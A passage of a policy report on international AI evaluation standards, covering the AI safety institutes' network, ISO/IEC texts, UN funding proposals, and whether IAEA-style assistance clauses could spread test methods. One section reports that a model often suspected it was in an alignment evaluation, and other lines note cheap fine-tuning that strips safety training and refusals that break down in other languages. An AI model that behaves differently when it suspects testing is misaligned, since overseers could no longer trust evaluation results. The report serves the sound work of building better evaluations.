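The members also run tests together. In an exercise published in July 2025, they tested AI agents, which are systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the aim as building better, shared ways to test agents. Joint tests help with this because if two institutes get different scores for the same model, they can look for the cause in their methods.

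*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists eight general points that the members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should set a clear objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not agreed on how flexible a template for test reports should be, or on how much evaluators should reveal about dangerous capabilities.

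In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is the closest thing so far to an international text on testing advanced AI. It mostly uses the word "should", as IAEA Safety Guides do, and creates no duties for governments or AI companies. It draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the American institute, and is written for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not make.

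### What an evaluation standard has to specify

Two laboratories can test the same model honestly and publish very different scores. A standard has to settle the choices that cause such differences, or at least require evaluators to report them. The table lists the main choices, with the advice from the network's document.

| What to settle | What can go wrong otherwise | The network's advice |
|---|---|---|
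| What the test measures | "Cyber skill" could mean answering exam questions or breaking into a server | Define the ability in advance and state what the definition leaves out |
| Access to the model | The public version may refuse tasks that the model is able to do | Record the model version, the provider and whether safeguards were on |
| Prompts and settings | A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak | Improve prompts on separate questions and record every change |
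| Scoring | A model allowed five attempts will score higher than with one | State the number of attempts, and check automated graders against human ones |
| Reporting | Readers may take a chance difference for a real one | Give the uncertainty and keep complete logs |

Suppose a national institute has 250 questions on finding flaws in software. Under the network's rule of thumb, it might use 5 questions to see how the model behaves, 195 to improve its prompts and settings, and the last 50 for the score it publishes. It must not look at those 50 while it is still adjusting prompts, because it could tailor the prompts to those questions and get a score that is too high. NAAIMES calls looking at them too early one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

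If the model then solves 30 of the 50, its score is 60%. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a second model that scores 66% may be no better. The institute would need about 200 questions in the final set to halve the margin.

The scoring rule can matter even more. A model with a 20% chance of solving each question on any one attempt will score about 20% if it gets a single attempt per question. If it gets five independent attempts and needs only one to succeed, its expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both figures are correct, but 20% is closer to what an ordinary user would see, and 67% is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

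Access is harder to standardise because the developer controls it. An outside evaluator who uses the public version tests the model together with its safeguards. To find out what the model could do without them, the evaluator may need a special version from the developer. NAAIMES tells evaluators to report which version they tested, but it has no power to make a developer provide one.

#### What the first document leaves out

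The document covers only automated tests, in which a computer program, often another AI model, marks the answers. Most of them measure capabilities. It excludes several other kinds of evaluation:

- attempts to get round a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous
- assessments that need a specialist to judge the work

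The network's document also does not cover how to interpret results. The Basic Safety Standards give a dose limit that a national regulation can copy, but the document has no score above which a model counts as dangerous. A government that required companies to test by this method would still have to decide what to do about a score of 60%.

The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some have already published papers on the open questions. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on top of models. A hospital chatbot, for instance, combines a model with the hospital's own instructions and documents, and could give unsafe advice even if the model did well in tests. Canada's institute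 argues for openness about aims and methods, but would let evaluators withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and go deeper only where these find something.

That last question matters a great deal for poorer countries because the network, in its document, asks for repeated trials, full records and human checks, all of which cost money. NAAIMES accepts that many evaluators will be short of resources, but it has not settled which steps they can skip, or whether a test version that needs less computing power still counts as good practice. Evaluators can at least save on software by using existing tools such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which include many public tests.

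#### ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A company can be certified under it without its models reaching any particular score on a test.

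ISO/IEC TS 4213 of 2022 is closer to evaluation. It covers measuring how well a program sorts things into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. Each scan has a right answer, so an evaluator can count the errors. These measures are much less helpful for a chatbot, which can answer a question in many ways. The committee has since begun a broader series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119.

Like the IAEA safety standards, these texts are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The European Union has linked evaluation methods more closely to its law. Companies can use its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code calls for evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure, apply to real conditions and can be repeated.

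### How quickly tests age

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic subjects. In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8%, according to Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. The tools probably account for some of the rise, but in less than two years the best models went from failing almost every question to answering most of them correctly.

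A test is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum, so it can no longer show which of them is more capable. Tests can also fail before that. In February 2026, OpenAI explained that SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, had lost its value for two other reasons, as the research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which can make them look more capable than they are. Many of the checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which makes models look less capable.

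The network's document describes a procedure rather than naming a test that every evaluator must use, so the procedure can stay the same while the questions change. It tells evaluators to check for saturation when they choose a test. It also suggests keeping questions or answers private so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident. But this makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the questions, and faulty marking was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified.

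#### Models that suspect a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

The model may consider the possibility that it is being tested and then carry on as usual, so the figure does not mean that it behaved differently in 96% of cases. But evaluators cannot simply assume that good behaviour in a test will continue in ordinary use. Engineers do not have this problem when they test a container for radioactive material by dropping it from nine metres, because the container cannot detect that it is being tested.

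NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any suspicion a model expresses that it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the results. It warns that a model may suspect a test without saying so, and that researchers are still working on ways to measure this. The problem is probably worst for tests of how a model tends to behave, which the first document does not cover. Tests of ability are probably less affected, because a model that cannot solve a maths problem will usually fail whether or not it suspects a test.

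### The proposed Global Fund for AI

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They used it to ask Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). He responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025).

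His report sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have little computing power, few experts and often unreliable electricity, while those in tier 4 develop their own advanced models. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Private investors rarely fund AI in the lowest tiers because the likely returns are too small.

The main proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. It would concentrate on tier 0 and help a group of countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country typically has a strategy, some basic computing power in universities or government institutions, and a few trial uses of AI in areas such as health and farming. Like the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the fund could pay out money as countries reach agreed targets, although the report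 gives no example in which a country has to adopt a testing standard.

Governments and charities would provide most of the money. The report also suggests that large technology companies could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower rate. The report compares the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, a similar scheme would take more than seven years to raise the minimum for the AI fund.

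Guterres promoted the fund at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Our target is $3 billion," he said, according to UN India, an amount he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In late November the fund was still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so raising the money will be up to his successor.

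#### Would it pay for testing?

The report defines the minimum every country needs as skills, computing power, data and models, together with a national strategy and international cooperation. It does not list the ability to test AI systems. A university that received computers and trained staff through the funding could still use them for evaluations, and according to the report, countries with basic technical skills can be expected to take part in writing international AI standards. But a government could spend its whole grant on farming and health applications without training any evaluators.

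Other schemes in the report offer training or expertise instead of money. The AI Skills Coalition, which the International Telecommunication Union runs with 50 partners, teaches AI skills to the general public. Germany's development agency trains officials in AI governance, including how to assess the impact of algorithms and buy AI systems for government. Of these schemes, the German training is the most similar to the IAEA's drafting courses.

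The United Nations reports that over 87% of the German programme's graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The figure is hard to interpret because several graduates may have worked on the same national strategy. It also does not show how many of the graduates' countries would have had a strategy without the course.

### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a political forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Neither has a budget for helping countries test AI.

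The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. By comparison, the network of institutes has ten members.

Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that most governments put capacity building first, while most companies, researchers and civil society groups put safety first. A government whose schools and hospitals barely use AI has an obvious reason to put access ahead of testing.

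The Dialogue produced no agreement on standards. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN office for digital technologies, gives the four points on which they saw views coming together:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build real capacity
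- gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit
- governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone

None of the four mentions evaluation. The co-chairs also noted that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task because they must hold intergovernmental talks to agree on common understandings about priority areas. Testing could become one of those areas, and South Korea already belongs to the network of institutes. The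 results of the talks will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

Another article, Joris de Mooij's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), argues that the formally equal participation of every country is both the UN's strength and its main difficulty, because it gives the process legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept. The network's ten members found it much easier to agree on a technical document, but about 158 UN members had no part in writing it, even if the EU's membership counts for all 27 of its countries.

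#### What the Panel does

The Scientific Panel gives governments a shared account of the evidence. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), forty independent experts wrote its first report in three months and presented it in Geneva. The Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue and also publishes shorter papers on particular subjects. It is explicitly non-political, and it does not certify models or set standards for testing them.

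In one of these papers, on capacity building and released on 22 November 2026, the Panel supports countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find where the systems fall short or are unsafe. allAfrica reports that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a creole, and a laboratory in London or San Francisco could easily miss this. Small countries therefore have knowledge that the larger institutes need.

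### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres made his clearest proposal on testing at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country carry out the measures. This is the first of the UN proposals described here to combine common tests with help in using them.

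UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also said the summit could help strengthen every country's ability to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. The proposal included no money for testing. In a closing statement, the summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, which several countries could share. Evaluators could use these pools if the governments in charge reserved computing time for them.

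Two leaders suggested conditions on market access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a buyer should be able to cut off an AI model in an emergency and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. Both conditions would apply to the company selling the system, whereas the IAEA's apply to the government receiving help.

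### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, offers the closest counterpart to the IAEA's country profiles. Its member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. To help governments and others apply it, UNESCO then developed the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines a particular AI system. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists both tools among the UN's work on AI.

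A readiness assessment covers a country's laws and policies, social and cultural conditions, research and education, economy and technical infrastructure. Local experts answer a long series of questions and consult officials, companies and civil society. The assessment ends with a report whose recommendations may include a new law or public body. Dozens of countries have started or completed an assessment. The UN Development Programme also runs its own AI assessments.

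These assessments measure whether a country is prepared to use and govern AI. They do not involve testing AI models or having foreign evaluators visit to check how well a national institute runs its tests. A country could follow every recommendation on ethics and education and still have nobody who can run a 250-question test of a model.

Chile was among the first countries to complete an assessment, and its government then introduced a bill to regulate AI in May 2024. But Chile had also adopted a national AI policy in 2021, before the methodology existed, so it was already interested in the subject. The bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, as the EU's AI Act does, which suggests the drafters took at least part of their design from Europe.

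## Whether assistance could spread AI evaluation standards without a treaty

No UN scheme yet gives a country computers or training on condition that it tests AI systems by an agreed method. A fund that did so would follow the example of the IAEA, which required countries to apply its safety standards when they received its experts and radiation sources.

### What the argument assumes

Governments without specialists often want rules they can use as written. Officials who received the IAEA's legal help kept asking for model wording until the agency published some. There are signs of a similar demand in AI. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), by Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, says that Costa Rica based its national AI strategy on international frameworks rather than inventing its own. But a strategy sets priorities and does not explain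 how to test a chatbot, so it is only an inference that governments will also want a ready-made test method. Most governments at the Geneva dialogue also put capacity building ahead of safety.

A voluntary text also spares governments the work of ratifying a treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a text could still become a common standard if national AI institutes agree on the best steps for a certain kind of evaluation and each country puts those steps into its own rules. Belfield was writing about countries that already have an institute and some regulation of AI. Other countries would need help first.

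The argument also assumes that assistance can come with conditions. In computing, the clearest precedents involve sales rather than gifts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a US programme that since 2007 has let approved foreign buyers receive certain sensitive goods without a licence for each shipment, provided they accept monitoring and limits on use. The US government extended this approach to AI chips worldwide in January 2025 but withdrew the new rule in May, which shows how quickly a condition that depends on one government can disappear.

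Some proposals come close to tying aid to testing. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) calls for a common framework for evaluating frontier models and for linking governance to fair access. According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot, the head of the 2025 Paris summit, called before the summit for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a world organisation to set binding standards. The fund and the organisation were separate initiatives, and a country could presumably have taken the money without adopting the standards.

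Finally, the argument depends on a duty that covers only assisted projects leading to national law. This is the least certain step, because nobody has yet observed it in AI. General laws did follow in the nuclear case, but the clause in the assistance agreements was only part of the reason.

### A clause modelled on Article II

Suppose a UN fund gives a country with no AI law 64 AI chips, testing software and training for ten officials. The government signs an agreement that adapts the safety clause of the IAEA's supplementary agreement: "The Government shall apply to the operations making use of the assistance the evaluation standards listed in the annex, as they may be revised from time to time."

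The health ministry uses the chips to run a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in English and a national language. The ministry built the chatbot by further training an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and modify, on local medical advice. The clause requires the ministry to test the chatbot before mothers use it.

The ministry's testers write 200 questions and ask the chatbot each one five times in each of two languages, which gives 2,000 answers. A second AI model marks all of them, and nurses check one in ten, which takes ten hours at three minutes an answer. The testers find unsafe advice in 3% of the English answers and 12% of those in the national language. They record the model version, the settings and the uncertainty, and send the results to the fund.

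The ministry has now met its duty under the clause, even though about one in eight answers in the national language was unsafe, because the standard covers only the method of testing and doesn't set a pass mark. The fund could add a pass mark, or require the ministry to explain what it will do about a bad result, but it would have to write either requirement into the agreement.

The ministry could not have relied on a test report from the model's original developer. Gomes describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. The ministry had no hostile aim, but its extra training could still have changed how the model responds. The clause should therefore require tests of the adapted version.

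#### What lies outside the clause

Most AI use in the country would be unaffected. The table applies the wording to six cases.

| Use of AI | Does the clause cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's chatbot on the donated chips | Yes | It uses the equipment |
| A university adapting a model on the same chips | Yes | It uses the equipment |
| A company running the university's model on its own servers | Unclear | The model came from an assisted operation but has left it |
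| A trained official testing a chatbot that the tax office bought | Unclear | Training is assistance too, but the tax office paid for the chatbot |
| A private hospital using a commercial chatbot | No | It received no assistance |
| A foreign company training a frontier model | No | The government that signed has no control over it |

The agreement's drafters could settle the unclear cases. In 1960, the IAEA's rules normally exempted radioactive material once it left an assisted facility. A similar exemption would be riskier for AI, because anyone with the university's model can copy it thousands of times at almost no cost. The fund could instead require the university to publish its test results with the model, so that anyone who downloads the model can read them.

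The agreement would also need a threshold, as the 1960 rules did, to exempt simple tools such as spelling checkers from the 2,000 tests. Training compute would be a poor measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but Gomes points out that people can adapt and run small models far below that level. A threshold based on use would suit the health ministry better. For example, the clause could cover any system that gives the public medical, legal or financial advice.

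Under the IAEA's model supplementary agreement, a government "shall apply" the agency's safety standards but need only "be guided by" its recommendations on physical protection. Researchers are still developing some AI test methods, especially for AI agents. An AI agreement could use the softer wording for those methods and the firmer wording for record-keeping.

#### From the clause to a national rule

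The ministry would soon reach the limits of its own powers. If a contractor runs the chatbot, the testers need its logs and notice of every change to the model, and the ministry can require both in the contract. Other ministries sharing the chips would need the same terms, and the finance ministry might then issue a government-wide rule that no department may buy a chatbot for public use without a test report in the agreed format.

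A government can often make such a rule without a vote in parliament, but the rule would not cover the private hospital. Only an act or regulation could do that. By then the country would have a few trained testers, a form that officials know how to use, and perhaps an embarrassing comparison between tested public chatbots and untested private ones. These would make a general law easier to write, though parliament would still need a reason to pass it.

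The pressure to extend the duty would probably be weaker for AI than it was for radiation. A hospital has to add up a nurse's doses from all its machines, whereas an official can test one chatbot thoroughly and ignore another in the same building. The fund might therefore have to require more at the start, such as a named testing office before it delivers the chips. It would have to offer training before applying this condition, or it would exclude the countries that most need help.

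### The leading AI states are not aid recipients

The United States, Britain, France and Russia do not appear on the IAEA list of countries with supplementary agreements. Assistance did not give the agency leverage over most of the leading nuclear powers, and an AI fund would likewise lack leverage over the leading AI powers. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China about 15%, so neither needs 64 chips from the UN.

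This matters more for AI than it did for radiation sources. If Ghana regulates its own hospitals well, its patients are safer even if another country regulates badly. But a government that tests its own chatbots carefully does not thereby protect its people from a dangerous model that someone develops and misuses abroad.

Recipients can still influence foreign developers as customers. Their purchasing rules could require a test report from any company that wants to sell to the government, and a market-access law could extend the requirement to private sales. One small country would have little bargaining power, since a company might choose not to sell there. Sixty countries that accepted the same report would be a more attractive market, and the company would need to prepare it only once.

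Companies also have reasons to want common rules. Belfield expects them to resist giving slightly different information to a dozen authorities, and Gomes notes that they tend to push for harmonisation when national rules diverge too far. But a company that helps write the common report may make it as undemanding as it can.

Countries on the list of recipients can also become more important over time. China signed its supplementary agreement in 1990 and now has a large and fast-growing nuclear industry. Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, three of the ten members of the AI institutes' network, are also on the list. A country that learns a test method as a recipient may later develop powerful models, and its officials would already know the method.

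### AI is available without UN help

A hospital can get a chatbot today more easily than it could get a cobalt-60 unit in the 1960s, when few places supplied them. It can subscribe to a commercial service or download a model. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free software lets people run small ones on ordinary computers. The price of using a model about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

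A fund's conditions will therefore have less force than the IAEA's. If the fund demands expensive tests for every use of its chips, a ministry can run its chatbot elsewhere without testing it. Gomes similarly expects restrictions on open-weight models to push users towards services that nobody monitors. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months.

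But a downloaded model doesn't supply everything a government needs. A study that Gomes cites found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. A university that wants to train a model in its own language may find these chips hard to get. Trained testers are also scarce. The condition would influence recipients most where the fund supplied both chips and expertise, and very little where a ministry only wanted a chatbot.

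An AI fund might also find it easier to enforce a condition than the IAEA did. Taking back a cobalt-60 unit would have harmed patients. A fund could pay in instalments or provide computing time at a remote data centre, and withhold further support if the tests stopped. Governments may dislike depending so heavily on a supplier. Gomes cites a warning that even allies might hesitate to use chips that someone else could switch off remotely.

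### There is no agreed text

A fund would have to choose among many overlapping AI texts, whereas the IAEA had one set of Basic Safety Standards for recipients to follow. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes global AI governance as increasingly fragmented. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected disagreements over regulating the internet to carry over into AI. Those disagreements had already led to contentious elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications networks.

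Even safety standards specialists have struggled to keep up with AI. Nuclear regulators from Britain, the United States and Canada thought consensus standards for AI in the nuclear industry were unlikely to be ready soon, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In the meantime, they treated existing nuclear standards as a starting point.

The IAEA did much the same in 1960, when it judged projects against other organisations' texts because its own were not ready. An AI fund could begin with the network's document on automated tests and add to it later. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the technical standards of ISO and NIST. Most of the political texts on their list set out principles or promises, so the technical standards would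 have to supply the test methods.

Governments may also find it easier to agree on how to measure something than on what to allow. Two countries can disagree about what a chatbot may say about politics and still count its medical errors the same way. What to measure is more contentious than how to measure it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), bias and discrimination fell outside the scope of Britain's AI Safety Institute when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. A country receiving assistance might care more about those problems than about biological weapons.

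### Tests age faster than laws change

A law that names a particular AI test may be out of date before officials have learned to use the test. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, have risen rapidly. Ghana's draft radiation regulations waited years for parliament, and few AI tests would stay useful for that long.

A national rule could instead refer to a standard "as revised", as Article II does and as Canada does with the IAEA transport regulations. The act would require testing by the current method, and the testing office would publish the details. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, see the ITU as a good model because governments regularly revise its rules at a world radio conference.

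This approach commits the government to future rules it has not read. Some constitutions may not allow a foreign body to change national law in this way. A new edition could also require more computing power or more human checks than the country can afford. The law could give the testing office a few months to object before an edition takes effect, and the fund could pay for any extra work the edition requires.

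Models change too. If a supplier updates its chatbot every month, a full retest each time would overwhelm an office with ten staff. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve in advance a plan that sets out which changes a manufacturer may make without a new review, as Rost explains. A testing office could likewise list the minor updates that need only a short test.

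Faster revision cannot solve every problem with testing. Rost points out that a test can show a model has an ability but cannot prove it lacks one, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure a quantity of uranium. A national rule can require a test report, but the report would not prove that the model is safe.

### Templates may serve their authors

Richer countries and AI companies would probably write most of the text that recipients get. The network's first document already draws heavily on an American draft. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international agency for AI. According to Quartz, companies would first draw up a list of requirements for countries to implement. Companies know their models best, so some involvement is hard to avoid, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass cheaply.

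The problem extends beyond poor countries. Rost cites criticism that industry had better access than civil society to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Gomes fears that poorer countries could receive systems for checking AI that they "can use but cannot govern", and suggests that regional organisations such as the African Union run some of the checks.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part in the UN discussions, like the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The fund would be more useful still if it paid for testers to join the groups that draft the standards.

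A recipient could also ask to use a different standard if it was equally effective, as the 1960 rules allowed. For example, a country might replace some English questions with tests in its own languages. The fund's experts would have to judge whether the substitute was good enough, so the donor would keep some control.

### How researchers judge the IAEA as a model for AI

The debate about an "IAEA for AI" is mostly about the agency's safeguards inspections, and much less about how voluntary safety standards enter national law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA, but few researchers want to copy it directly.

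Critics stress how AI differs from nuclear technology. Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear weapons need special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, whereas AI is mainly software with many uses. They expected containment to be difficult or impossible, especially with open-source models. Besides the ITU, they prefer the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for approving products and the IPCC as a model for assessing evidence. Stewart also doubts the nuclear model in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

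Other doubts are political. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that the atomic bombings of 1945 made nuclear danger obvious, while experts still disagreed about when and how AI might threaten global security. He lists safety standards among the IAEA functions that could be useful for AI, but warns that the IAEA relies on powerful states to enforce its findings. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, argues that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

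Belfield makes one of the fullest cases for an International AI Agency, which would set standards, monitor frontier AI and share its benefits. He considers the IAEA largely successful. In reply to critics, he argues that evaluations can produce the missing evidence about risk. He also argues that training a frontier model is a physical process, even if the finished model is not physical, because it requires enormous data centres. He accepts that his proposal would be much less convincing if frontier training no longer needed huge amounts of computing.

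RSIS (2023), a commentary from Singapore, suggests that an agency of this kind could help align American and European rules. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that AI may need an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the IAEA and the ITU as examples (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

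Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools individually rather than arguing for or against a whole agency. She rates a public database of information about AI models as highly feasible. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible because it needs their consent, and compulsory lists of data-centre hardware as less feasible because no international body has the power to demand them.

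The intangibility of AI is a weaker objection to spreading standards than to inspections. The IAEA's safety standards spread as texts, through lawyers, courses and model regulations, and AI test methods can spread the same way. Enforcement is still harder for AI, because a regulator will never find every copy of a downloaded model, whereas a radiation regulator can keep a register of dangerous sources and visit each one. A duty on organisations that offer AI services to the public would therefore be easier to enforce than a duty on everyone who has a model.

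*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers whether an AI body should both promote and control the technology, as the IAEA does. Such a body could attach its standards to the assistance it provides, but its interest in spreading AI may make it lenient with a recipient that tests badly. The review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals into seven models and places enforcing standards and distributing benefits in separate ones. Spreading standards through assistance needs elements of both.

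### What "without a treaty" means

Treaties helped spread the IAEA's standards. The agency's Statute and every supplementary agreement are treaties, and wider treaties reinforced the standards. But no single worldwide treaty required every state to follow the Basic Safety Standards.

Signing a supplementary agreement is simpler than negotiating a worldwide treaty. Under Article VII of the IAEA model text, the agreement takes effect once both sides have signed, without separate ratification, although some countries' constitutions may still require parliament's approval. The agreement takes most of its administrative terms from a standard agreement of the UN Development Programme. An AI fund could also reuse standard terms and add a page on testing.

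A fund could avoid even these small treaties by signing a grant contract with a university or a memorandum with a ministry. It would then rely mainly on its power to stop paying. That might be enough for a three-year project, but a memorandum with one ministry might not survive a change of government or oblige other ministries to cooperate.

The binding rules that helped in the nuclear case are mostly missing for AI. No worldwide treaty requires a country to have an AI regulator, and AI has no equivalent of the transport treaties that made IAEA tests compulsory. Some governments want such rules. Balakrishnan asked the UN to consider a framework convention on AI, a broad treaty that would set principles and create institutions. In the same week, more than 20 countries and the EU called for binding international oversight of frontier models, according to Garekar. If they succeed, assistance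 would help countries carry out a treaty instead of spreading standards without one.

### Three possible results

Assistance could plausibly spread shared test methods without a new treaty. The network's document, free software and a training course would allow testers in different countries to produce comparable results. Donors could require the method in the projects they fund, and other offices might copy it because it saves work. Parliaments would not need to pass a law. However, a country could adopt the method and still do very little testing.

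**National duties to test** need a decision by each government, and probably help from local lawyers. They would most likely start in public services, where purchasing rules can require tests. General duties on private companies would take longer and could stall, as Kenya's and Ghana's radiation regulations did. Money for testers' salaries may matter as much as the wording of the duties. Even in the EU, which has a large staff and binding law, only three of the 27 member states had appointed both of the required national authorities by early 2025, according to Rost.

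Assistance is unlikely to produce limits on frontier developers. A recipient country can refuse to buy a model, but it cannot stop a company abroad from training one. According to Rost, as of early 2026 even Britain's institute, which tests frontier models before release, could not force a developer to provide access or delay a launch. Limits would have to come from the governments where developers are based, from large markets such as the EU, or from countries that control the supply of chips. Belfield proposes supplying advanced chips only to states whose regulation an international agency has certified. He models this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it would need the kind of wide agreement that assistance was supposed to avoid.
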